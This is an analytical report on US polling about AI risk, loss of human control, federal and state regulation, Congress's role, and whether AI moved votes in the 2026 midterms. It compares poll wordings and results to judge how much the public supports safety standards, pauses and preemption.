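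Some Americans worry about the worst case without rejecting AI. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, so half gave neither answer. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 20% of adults had that concern without expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives day to day. In ABC's poll, more people called AI bad for society (57%) than bad for them personally (49%).

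### How the danger ranks against others

Most Americans are worried to some degree about losing control of AI, but it seldom ranks first when pollsters compare it with other dangers. The most direct comparison comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, in which 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% had no opinion. When CBS News asked about the two worries separately, most people worried that models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about misuse.

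The 33% is the share of Americans who chose autonomous agents over human misuse as the greater worry. The share who worry about autonomous agents at all could be far higher. The forced choice also doesn't measure how much more people worry about one danger than the other. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded from the result that Americans are "much more worried" about human misuse, but a respondent who was slightly more worried about it counted the same as one who thought rogue agents were a fantasy. The poll does show that many people hold both concerns. At least 40% of adults (73 − 33) were concerned that AI could threaten human survival but did not choose autonomous agents as the greater worry.

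People have sensible reasons to put misuse first. Criminals already use AI for fraud, and human dishonesty is more familiar to most people than a machine that doesn't follow instructions. The two options also overlap, for example when a hacker releases an agent that then attacks targets nobody chose.

Jobs are the other main rival. Four polls since August 2025 asked the same respondents about work and about control or survival.

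| Poll | Work | Control or survival | Lead for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026, via Ortutay and Sanders | About 8 in 10 say protecting workers is highly important | About 8 in 10 say keeping AI under human control is highly important | About 0 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025, via Ipsos | 71% are concerned that AI will put too many people out of work permanently | 67% say AI will have consequences that people can't control | 4 points |
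| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026, via 商傳媒 | 84% see AI as a threat to American workers | 62% worry that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 22 points |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026, via ABC News | 65% see a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs | 33% see a high risk of human extinction | 32 points |

Americans rank concerns about work further ahead of loss of control when the question about control describes a more catastrophic outcome. When respondents judged human control as a goal, it tied with protecting workers. When they judged a danger to humanity's future or its extinction, that danger ranked far behind concerns about work. These results come from four polls with different samples, scales and questions about work, so they can't prove that severity is the cause. But the pattern suggests that the low rank of extinction doesn't show how Americans rank loss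 of control in general.

Voters saw several threats to American workers: 84% named AI, 74% competition from foreign workers, 73% large corporations and 60% illegal immigration, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). General pessimism about work doesn't fully explain the concern about AI, which came first by ten points.

Other surveys confirm that job loss is a common fear. Gallup (2026) calls it a top concern about AI, and in a May survey of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) found that a majority expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026) reports that half of the 4,531 adults Reuters/Ipsos polled in June feared AI could put someone in their household out of work. People can picture a relative losing a job more easily than they can picture losing control of AI, which fits Jain's view that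 the extinction risk remains theoretical for most voters.

ABC's list allows the widest comparison. Of its respondents, 73% called hacking of secure computer systems a high risk, followed by job losses (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%), greater economic inequality (54%) and extinction (33%). Respondents rated each item separately, so the results don't show which danger each person would put first. The five shares add up to 287%, which means the average respondent rated nearly three of the five as high risks.

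Concerns ranked similarly in YouGov's survey about technology in general. In that survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation, 83% about privacy, 79% about children's development and 76% about government surveillance, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The leading concerns are all things that people can already see happening. When YouGov asked about possible causes of human extinction in 2023, 46% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and at least four other possible causes concerned more people.

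A risk's rank also doesn't necessarily show how much people want to prevent it. Someone who thinks job losses are nearly certain and extinction has a 5% chance would rate job losses as the higher risk, but might still think preventing extinction matters more. None of these surveys asked people which danger they would most want to prevent.

The top danger on ABC's list, "AI hacking secure computer systems", could mean criminals using AI to break in or an AI system breaking in without instructions. By October, malfunctioning AI agents and intrusions into company networks were among the causes of public alarm, according to 商傳媒. Respondents who had those stories in mind were expressing a fear of losing control. If they were a large part of the 73% who rated hacking a high risk, loss of control ranks higher among Americans' worries than the 33% for extinction suggests.

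## What Americans expect of Congress, and whether the issue moves votes

Polls on AI measure three separate opinions: that government should do more about AI, that the federal government should take the lead, and that Congress in particular should act. News stories often treat them as one. But a voter who wants more regulation may want it from her state legislature, and a voter who wants the federal government to lead may be thinking of the president or a federal agency. When pollsters ask separately, about two-thirds of Americans want more regulation, about half want the federal government to lead, and only about a quarter pick Congress from a list of possible overseers.

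### Whether government should do more

The best evidence that Americans want more regulation comes from two surveys in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In February and March 2026, 65% of adults said government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, 68% said so, while 22% said government had done about the right amount and 8% said it had done too much. The small rise could easily be due to chance.

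The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 members of a probability panel in the spring and 1,320 in the summer, and 1,241 of them took part both times. The summer survey had a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of error of ±3.5 points, so the 68% is well above half even allowing for sampling error.

People who are pessimistic about AI are the most likely to want more regulation, but many others want it too. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* breaks down the spring results by what people expected AI to do to the country over ten years. Among those who expected a very negative impact, 83% said government had done too little, as did 57% of those who expected equally good and bad effects and 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The most optimistic group made up only 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people, so its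 figure could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

Other pollsters got similar results with different questions. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October and 12% wanted less. Navigator also publishes advice on political messaging, so its results call for some caution, but its figure is almost the same as Annenberg's. International Business Times reported that majorities of both parties supported stricter government regulation in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll.

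None of these questions mentioned control, so respondents who wanted more regulation could have been thinking of fake videos, job losses or electricity bills. Labow's AP-NORC poll, conducted online and by phone from 24 to 28 September, is more useful here because respondents rated human control as a priority for the US government, and roughly 8 in 10 adults considered it highly important. This is strong evidence that Americans see human control as a proper job for the federal government. It doesn't show that they think the government is failing at it or that they want a new law, since someone satisfied with voluntary agreements between the White House and AI companies could have given the same answer.

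Annenberg measured dissatisfaction and AP-NORC measured the importance of control, but neither survey asked about both. If both samples describe the same public, at least 48% of adults hold both views (80 + 68 − 100). The share is probably higher, because people who care about control have more reason to be dissatisfied.

Americans also say they want action soon. In *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026), 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent. The question named the federal government, so the result can't show whether voters would have preferred someone else to do it.

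### Who should take the lead

In its spring survey, Annenberg asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were unsure or didn't answer. Among people who chose either, 78% chose the federal government (52 of 67 percentage points).

A third of the sample had no opinion on which level of government should lead, but only 1% had none on whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount on regulating AI. The difference makes sense, since a person can notice that nobody seems to be in charge of AI without knowing how American law divides the work between the federal government and the states.

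In a *Fox News Poll* survey (Balara, 2025), 1,001 registered voters chose who should oversee AI from a longer list of options, and no option reached 30%. Two polling firms, one Democratic and one Republican, directed the survey between 12 and 15 December 2025 and drew the sample at random from a national voter file. Interviewers reached 746 people by phone, and the other 255 answered online after receiving a text message. The margin of error was ±3 points.

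In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between safety standards led by the federal government and standards led by AI companies.

| Poll | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balara (Fox News), December 2025 | Tech industry, state governments, Congress, the president, no regulation | 28%, 26%, 24%, 11%, about 10% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Federal government, state governments | 52%, 15% (33% unsure) |
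| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government-led standards, company-led standards | 62%, 24% (14% unsure) |

The Fox and AI Policy Institute polls found similar splits between government and industry. In the Fox poll, 61% of voters chose some part of government (26 + 24 + 11) and 28% chose the tech industry. In the institute's survey, the split was 62% to 24%. Support for the federal government looks very different in the two polls because the institute offered it as the only alternative to the companies, whereas Fox divided the pro-government vote three ways. Many voters who would most like their state to oversee AI would apparently still take federal standards over letting companies set their own.

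Congress and the president together got 35% in the Fox poll, only nine points more than the states, while the federal government led the states by 37 points in Annenberg's survey. The wording may explain some of the difference, because "Congress" and "the president", more than "the federal government", bring to mind particular politicians, whom many voters dislike. The two polls also sampled different populations, and the Fox answers that Balara reports don't include "not sure".

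None of the three questions offered independent experts as an answer, though many people might have preferred it. Navigator found that Americans most trust independent experts outside both the government and the AI industry to regulate AI. Such experts could write binding rules only if a legislature or an agency gave them the power, so people can prefer them and still want Congress to act. But the finding suggests that some people who chose "government" or "industry" from a short list were giving their second choice.

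### Whether Congress in particular should act

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% agreed with the statement about Congress and losing control, but in the Fox poll only 24% chose Congress to oversee AI. The different questions could explain this 60-point gap even if voters' opinions didn't change between December and June. Voters in the institute's survey could agree that Congress should act without rejecting other options, while those in the Fox poll had to choose Congress over every alternative. Someone who wants states to oversee AI from day to day could still agree that Congress should make sure nobody loses control of it.

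Overseeing an industry is also different from legislating about it. Congress usually passes a law and leaves an agency to write and enforce the detailed rules, as it did with medicines and aircraft. Fox didn't list a federal agency, so voters who wanted a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration had to decide whether that counted as Congress, the president or neither. The 24% who chose Congress probably understates support for a federal law. Still, the result shows that Congress isn't the obvious choice for most voters, because the four-point gap between Congress and the tech industry is within sampling error.

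In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 54% of registered voters said that Congress wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 57% said the same of the Trump administration, including a third of Republicans, according to 商傳媒. These answers don't show whether voters wanted hearings, laws or simply more public concern. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes the Reuters story, which says voters want "the government" to write new regulations, but that could mean Congress or an agency.

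The AI Policy Institute came closer to asking voters whether Congress should act where the president already has. Its survey asked whether to authorise, through legislation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office that tests advanced AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and bioweapons. The office exists only by executive action, so a future administration could close it. Of the voters surveyed, 64% supported authorising it, 17% were opposed and 20% weren't sure. Support for putting the testing into law was at least as high as support for government safety testing of AI models, which 59% had backed earlier in the survey.

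However, the question didn't give both sides of the choice between a law and an executive order. Its argument in favour mentioned consistent testing "regardless of who is in office", which is a reason to prefer a law. Its argument against was about bureaucracy and government influence over the industry, which are objections to the office whether or not Congress authorises it. Voters heard no argument for leaving the matter to the president, such as that he can change the office's work faster as the technology changes.

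### What Congress has done

By early October 2026, Congress hadn't passed any law to regulate AI, 商傳媒 reported, and observers didn't expect progress until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Congress has passed narrower measures that touch on AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or made with AI, without their consent. 商傳媒 also reported in October that Congress had passed a bill on investment in China that covers semiconductors and AI. Neither measure requires developers to show that they can control their systems.

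Several proposals before Congress in June would do more. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to protect employees of AI companies who report safety risks. Another bill would have required companies to test their most powerful systems before releasing them. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a bill with Representative Greg Casar, has argued for action by warning that AI more intelligent than humans "could escape our control with catastrophic consequences", according to Common Dreams.

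Meanwhile, the White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Trump announced in the autumn that several leading developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits, but the agreements didn't specify any consequences for companies that break them. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* reports that he had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. AI developers faced few binding federal rules when voters said that October that they wanted stricter regulation, and the voters' answers might have been different if Congress had already passed a major law.

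### Whether states should regulate until Congress does

With no federal AI law, much of the debate has been about whether states may write their own. Preemption means a federal law bars states from making or enforcing their own rules. Its supporters in the AI industry say companies can't easily follow 50 different sets of rules, and its opponents say it would eliminate the only binding rules there are. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but similar proposals have come back since.

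The AI Policy Institute asked the voters it surveyed which of three positions on state AI regulation came closest to their own. Half said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, 20% said states should be allowed to set their own regulations, 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, and 14% weren't sure.

The AI Policy Institute adds the 50% to the 20% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority, either for now or permanently. Adding the 50% to the 16% also gives 66% who seem willing to have states stop regulating once Congress has acted. Most voters therefore oppose preemption while there is no federal law to replace the state laws, but most would apparently accept it as part of such a law.

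The question didn't describe a federal law, and voters' support would depend on what the law said. A voter who chose "until Congress passes federal legislation" may have imagined strict national standards, and she might well object if Congress passed a law that only encouraged voluntary testing and then used it to cancel her state's tougher rules. A pollster could test this by describing a weak federal law to a random half of a sample and a strict one to the other half, then asking each half whether that law should override state laws.

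The institute calls preemption the "weakest-performing proposal" in its survey. Preemption was one of three options, while most other proposals competed with only one alternative, so its share would probably have been smaller even if it had been equally popular. The option's wording also left out a single national standard, the main argument for preemption. A voter who wanted one could easily have chosen the option that drew 50% instead. Support for preemption is low in this survey, but 16% is probably close to the lowest figure a fairly worded question could produce.

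These results are compatible with Annenberg's finding that only 15% want states to take the lead, because a voter can prefer federal leadership and still think her state should act in the meantime.

### Trust in the parties and the president

Two polls asked which party would handle AI better, and neither party had an advantage. NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters by phone and online from 27 February to 3 March 2026. *Poll* (Smith, 2026), NBC's own account, reports that 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. The Washington Times (2026) gives the detailed answers about the parties, which are close to AP-NORC's September results among adults.

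| Which party would do better on AI | NBC, registered voters | AP-NORC, adults |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 19% | 23% |
| Republicans | 20% | 21% |
| Neither is good enough | 33% | 39% |
| Little difference, or another answer | 24% | about 17% |

Neither party's lead is larger than sampling error. The share who saw neither party as better is nearly the same in both polls, at 57% for NBC and about 56% for AP-NORC. The AP-NORC figure includes everyone who didn't choose a party, some of whom may have skipped the question. In the seven months between the polls, AI became much more prominent in the news and leaders of AI companies began calling for a slowdown, but neither party gained a clear lead on the issue.

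A voter who thinks both parties would handle AI badly can still prefer a bipartisan law to no law. But distrust of the parties could reduce support for particular bills, especially those that would give officials wide discretion. Voters also have doubts about the government's own use of AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% opposed letting the US government use AI to choose military targets, up from 49% in August 2025.

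Trump's ratings on AI are poor. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of his handling of the issue and 67% disapproved, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Reuters/Ipsos found in November that 26% of registered voters approved and 56% disapproved. Among people who gave an opinion, approval was 32% in both polls (31 out of 98 and 26 out of 82). The 11-point drop in disapproval doesn't show that he became less unpopular, because 18% of the Reuters/Ipsos voters gave neither answer, compared with about 2% in the AP-NORC poll.

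Trump's low approval on AI hasn't made Democrats the trusted party on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI and 23% said they trusted the Democratic Party more, so at least 44% disapproved without saying they trusted Democrats more. On most national issues, people who dislike what the president is doing can turn to the other party, but many of them don't seem to think they can on AI.

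Annenberg found a similar pattern in spring 2026 when it asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, the highest share for any of the eight. Most people thought there would have been a difference, and their answers largely followed party loyalty.

### Whether AI moves votes

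An issue changes people's votes only if they care about it, see a difference between the candidates on it, and find that it outweighs their other reasons for choosing a candidate. The polls on trust suggest that voters often see no difference between the candidates on AI. How much AI appears to matter to voters depends heavily on whether pollsters ask them to rate it alone or rank it against other issues.

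Far more voters call AI regulation urgent than rank AI among their top issues. In a Fox poll published on 28 May 2026, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In a survey of registered voters that The Argument began the next day, about 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Both results can be true because a voter can call many issues urgent but could name only two as top issues. Someone struggling to pay her rent may well leave AI out of those two, even if she thinks regulating it is urgent.

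Navigator's October survey similarly found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, but ranked it below inflation and the economy. According to 商傳媒, even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is very worried about advanced AI, told Reuters that AI was important but not the top issue for most Americans, and that it shouldn't be.

On this evidence, AI might have decided few votes. If 6% of voters have AI among their top two issues, and 44% of them trust one party more on it, the same share as among adults in the AP-NORC poll, then roughly 2.6% of voters (0.06 × 0.44) both care about AI that much and see one party as better on it. Many of them would have voted for that party anyway, though even 1% of voters can decide a close Senate race. The 2.6% estimate could be too low, because people who care a lot about AI are probably more likely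 to trust one party more on it, and because AI may have mattered to more people by November.

In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, while 15% expected it to become less important. This is a prediction about politics in general, and it could come true even if AI remained a low priority for most voters. For example, if the share of voters who put AI in their top two issues doubled from 6% to 12%, 88% would still leave it out of their top two.

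The prediction came true in at least one respect, because data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, became a major election issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that, in exit polls, AI data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most crucial issue. Large majorities opposed having one in their community, nationally and in every Senate battleground.

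But people can oppose a data centre without fearing a loss of control over AI. They have local reasons to object, such as its heavy electricity use and its effects on power bills and neighbourhoods. Annenberg's two surveys suggest that views on data centres and on AI regulation can change separately. Between spring and summer, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, well beyond sampling error. Over the same four months and among mostly the same people, the share who said government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only two or three points. If anger about data centres had mainly been about unregulated AI, both figures should have risen sharply.

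It is also hard to tell whether data centres changed anyone's vote. Most voters who opposed them backed Democrats, and CBS News concluded that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates. But the same pattern could appear even if the issue had no effect. For example, 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans might all vote for their own party. If 45 of the Democrats and 30 of the Republicans opposed data centres, 60% of the opponents (45 out of 75) would vote Democratic, even though the issue changed no one's vote.

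The exit polls also include some evidence that party mattered more than the data centre issue. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The issue could still have swayed a small number of them, which could have been enough in a close race.

Ohio's Senate race is the best candidate for an effect on votes, because data centres were an issue there. According to CBS News (2026), voters who opposed data centres in their community supported Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, who defeated the Republican senator Jon Husted. Brown also had big leads among younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was bad. These groups overlap, and in Annenberg's summer survey adults under 30 were the age group most opposed to local data centres. The exit poll can't show whether a young Ohioan voted for Brown because of data centres,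 the economy or a habit of voting for Democrats.

Polls about advanced AI also don't show whether the issue changes votes. Mousicos reported shortly before the election that over half of voters in Bryson Gillette's September poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI, under a headline about how the issue could affect how people vote. People oppose many things that they never vote on, so this opposition could affect votes only if voters knew where their candidates stood on superintelligence and cared enough to choose between them on that basis.

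An experiment could better measure whether a candidate's position on AI moves votes. A pollster would ask respondents to choose between two imaginary candidates whose party, economic plans and position on AI vary at random. If candidates won 50% of choices when they opposed mandatory safety standards and 54% when they favoured them, supporting the standards would add four points on average. The pollster could compare that with the effect of a position on taxes or health care, and could test separately whether voters respond to a promise about loss of control or only to one about data centres. The effect would probably be smaller in real campaigns, since many voters never learn what their candidates think about AI.

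Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, argues that either party could gain if it convinced the public that it had the right approach. A large share of voters have no preferred party on AI, which supports his argument. The gain would probably be modest while so few people rank AI among their most important issues, but a party that sought it would face little public opposition. Only 12% of Americans in Navigator's survey wanted less regulation, and only 8% in Annenberg's thought government had done too much. These polls give little reason to expect that a member of Congress would lose many votes by voting for an AI law, even if she gained few.

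## Which measures people choose when a cost or an alternative is named

Lawmakers deciding on AI rules face tradeoffs, because a strict rule may slow down a useful technology and passing one measure can mean dropping another. Several polls have given respondents similar choices by naming a drawback or offering an alternative, rather than simply asking whether government should do more about AI. In these polls, majorities still support mandatory safety standards. Support for a pause or a ban ranges from about a fifth to about two-thirds, depending largely on the alternative.

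### Mandatory standards, a temporary ban or no regulation

In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to compare three policies for the most advanced AI, two at a time. The first was no regulation, which would place no requirements on companies that make AI models and leave users solely responsible for illegal activity. The second was mandatory standards, which would require companies to build in safeguards against bioweapons and loss of control. The third was a ban on building systems more powerful than existing ones until research proved that such systems would be safe. The institute separately asked whether submitting the most advanced models for government review before release should be mandatory or voluntary for companies.

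| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |

The two questions described the ban in almost the same words, but 63% of voters chose it over no regulation and only 21% chose it over mandatory standards. At least 42% of voters (63 − 21) therefore chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. In its report, the AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of leaving AI unregulated more than a call for prohibition, and the numbers support that.

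The 21% understates support for a ban because it leaves out people who would accept one but prefer standards. In June, the actual alternative to a ban was voluntary testing, and the institute didn't ask voters to choose between those two. If it had, support for a ban would probably have been between 21% and 63%.

Mandatory standards were the most popular of the three options. At least 44% of voters (78 + 66 − 100) must have chosen them both times, while at most 21% can have ranked the ban first and at most 8% no regulation. If the institute had offered all three at once, standards would almost certainly have led.

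It is less clear whether people would give the same answers if told of a drawback. The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the published wording of the three questions on standards and the ban contains no counterargument, and neither option mentions slower innovation, higher prices or competition with China. "No regulation" was also an extreme alternative, since even someone who dislikes regulation may think a company should answer for a dangerous product. When the survey offered milder alternatives, such as voluntary review or standards led by companies, between 62% and 69% chose the stricter option, compared with 78% when the alternative was no regulation.

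### How results vary by question format

The survey's results also differ by format. Its three agree/disagree statements about control drew the most support.

| Format | Questions | Support for the stricter position | Opposition or support for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree/disagree, with no arguments | 3 | 82–86% | 6–8% |
| Forced choice between more and less oversight | 5 | 62–78% | 8–24% |
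| Support/oppose, with an argument on each side | 3 | 59–71% | 13–23% |

On average, 84% agreed with the statements, 68% chose more oversight in the forced choices, and 65% supported the single proposals. Differences between the policies may explain some of the gap of about 16 to 19 points between the first format and the other two.

Three questions about nearly the same policy, a formal review of advanced models before release, allow a cleaner comparison. When the question gave an argument on each side, including that a review could create red tape and slow innovation, 65% supported the review. When the alternative was to rely mostly on companies' own tests and step in after problems occur, 68% preferred the review. When the alternative was voluntary review and the question gave no arguments, 65% preferred a required one. Mentioning red tape made no visible difference, but the same people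 answered all three questions and may have wanted to be consistent.

In the survey, voters' answers about data centres changed with the alternative they were offered. Asked to choose between no new data centres in their community and data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to keep them out. When the data centres came with AI guardrails, such as safety requirements, transparency rules and help for displaced workers, only 38% chose to keep them out and 47% chose to allow them. The 9-point lead for allowing them is only slightly larger than sampling error.

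Support for the local data centre ban fell 19 points when voters could choose a regulated alternative, compared with 42 points for the ban on more powerful AI. Opposition to data centres is apparently firmer, perhaps because safety rules for AI models don't address neighbours' concerns about noise and electricity. The 19-point drop is still surprisingly large, given that the rules don't cover the buildings themselves.

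### When slower progress is the price

Other pollsters have stated a cost directly. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that supports more oversight of AI companies, paid for one of these polls. Its *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) and its press release, *Instead of Listening to Americans*, give the details. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports the Fox News result only in round numbers.

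| Poll | Safer option | Stated cost or rival goal | Chose the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, adults | Require companies to meet independent safety standards | Slower AI development | 86% |
| Gallup, 2025, adults | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security | Slower development of AI capabilities | About 80% |
| Balara (Fox News), December 2025, registered voters | Develop AI carefully | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% |
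| Lange (Reuters/Ipsos), September 2026, adults | Develop AI safely and responsibly | Staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% |
| Demand Progress, 2025, voters | More government oversight | Slower AI progress | 57% |

All five results are majorities, but slower development is a weak test of support because many Americans want it anyway. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 77% of the same adults wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, so at least 63% (86 + 77 − 100) both supported the standards and wanted slower development or a halt. For them, "even if it slows down AI development" described a benefit, or at least no drawback. At most 23% of adults supported the standards without wanting a slowdown or halt.

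The 86% is still useful evidence because only 9% opposed the requirement, and the question named independent standards that companies would have to meet, which is more specific than guardrails in general. In the same poll, 91% of adults thought it important for the country to establish guardrails, including 74% who said "very important". The share who supported a compulsory measure, in a question that mentioned a slowdown, was only slightly lower, although "important" and "support" aren't the same scale.

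Gallup asked whether the government should "maintain" rules, which may have suggested to respondents that AI developers already faced federal safety rules. Gallup notes that it didn't explore which rules people had in mind. Only 9% wanted the government to put speed first, and 11% were unsure.

Demand Progress got a much lower figure, even though the group would have benefited from a higher one. In its survey, 79% of registered voters thought companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57% preferred more government oversight with slower progress. The mention of slower progress could explain the 22-point gap. So could the switch from companies proving safety to the government overseeing them, because many people who want safe products don't want officials to have more power.

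### When the rival goal is beating other countries

Many Americans value staying ahead of other countries, so naming that as the alternative tests support for AI safety harder than naming speed alone. Lange reports that in a September 2026 Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults for Reuters, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. The margin of error was ±3 points.

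The wording slightly favoured safety. Few people would say they favour irresponsible development, while "staying ahead" may sound like a contest that matters mainly to companies and the military. Respondents also didn't have to say how much of a lead they would give up. Someone who chose safety because she expects the United States to stay ahead regardless would give the same answer as someone willing to let China win.

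National advantage gets more support when the alternative is developers' freedom rather than safety. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% of likely voters prioritized keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", while 17% prioritized giving developers freedom to innovate. So large majorities seem to rank safety above national advantage and national advantage above companies' freedom. However, the survey combined strategic advantage and keeping AI from enemies in one option, and voters may have cared mostly about keeping it from enemies.

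Some evidence suggests that an argument about China can reduce support. The institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and the argument against it was that China would continue developing AI without restrictions. Support was 55% and opposition 26%, the weakest result among the eight proposals presented with arguments. A bill requiring safety tests before release, for which the opposing argument was only about slower innovation and government control, had 71% support and 13% opposition. The China argument may explain the difference, but so may the proposal's international nature and the opposing argument's reference to the influence of foreign governments.

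### Required testing after a full debate

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives respondents much more to think about than one sentence about a drawback. In what it calls a public consultation survey, people read a briefing and consider arguments for and against a proposal before they decide. Experts from each side of the debate review the text so that the arguments are the strongest in use.

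For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The survey took about 20 minutes. Respondents first read about the benefits and dangers of AI, including that some experts worry highly autonomous programs could become uncontrollable and others think this concern is exaggerated. They then read a proposal to require AI programs to pass tests before companies, banks, hospitals or government agencies could use them for decisions with a large effect on people. They rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides, and saw the proposal again before giving their verdict.

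After considering the arguments, 79% of respondents favoured required testing and 20% opposed it, even though a majority found every opposing argument convincing.

| Argument against required testing, shortened | Very or somewhat convincing | Very convincing |
|---|---|---|
| It would let federal officials build their own bias into AI | 69% | 25% |
| Private companies can deal with risks faster than government | 64% | 22% |
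| Existing law already makes companies liable for harm | 62% | 20% |
| Too much caution would hurt innovation and raise costs | 60% | 20% |
| Companies will fix problems to avoid losing customers | 59% | 19% |

Each supporting argument was convincing to between 77% and 84% of respondents, and very convincing to between 33% and 47%. Many people accepted points on both sides. In the first pair, 83% found the argument that government should prevent harm before it occurs convincing, and 60% found the argument that it should wait for clear evidence of a problem convincing, so at least 43% were convinced by both. Some of this overlap is probably due to people's tendency to agree with survey statements, but a person can also reasonably see merit in opposing arguments.

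The argument about distrust of government was more persuasive than the one about slowing innovation, which ranked fourth of the five arguments here. Most questions in other polls that name a downside mention slower progress. A harder test of support for mandatory standards would ask about officials' power over AI. The relatively low 57% for "government oversight" in the Demand Progress poll is consistent with this result.

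After hearing the case against the testing proposal, the respondents also scored it from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable". Seventy percent gave it more than 5, 15% gave it exactly 5 and 15% gave it less. At least 9% of adults therefore favoured the proposal but rated it no better than tolerable.

According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 78% also favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and require companies to fix any problems, and 74% favoured making companies disclose how they had trained them if the government asked. No control group answered without reading the briefing, so these results show what respondents thought after the debate but not how much the debate changed their opinions.

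The required tests would cover lawbreaking, security, bias and professional good practice in programs that decide matters such as loans and medical coverage. They wouldn't check whether a powerful system could escape human control. A treaty to ban weapons that use AI to fire on targets without human control was the closest to that danger of the six proposals in the university's announcement. One argument for it was that such weapons were too likely to get out of control. Arguments against it included that the weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that a ban could give enemies an advantage. More respondents found the arguments for the treaty convincing (74% to 81%) than the arguments against it (60% to 64%), and in the end 74% favoured it. This is good evidence that people will accept a military disadvantage to keep humans in control of weapons, but weaker evidence about general-purpose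 AI.

### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In the AP-NORC poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, 64% of adults said so, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. This is the most reliable of the autumn results on pace because AP-NORC used a probability panel. It is better evidence of dissatisfaction with the pace than of support for a policy, since someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it down.

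In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and 32% were unsure or didn't answer. Sixty-nine percent said they had followed the news of AI companies' own calls for a slowdown, and that news may have made the idea seem more reasonable.

Comparing this with the poll's question about staying ahead shows that at least 18% of adults (73 − 55) put safe development first without saying that a slowdown would be good. They may think companies can make AI safer without slowing down, or they may not know what a slowdown would involve.

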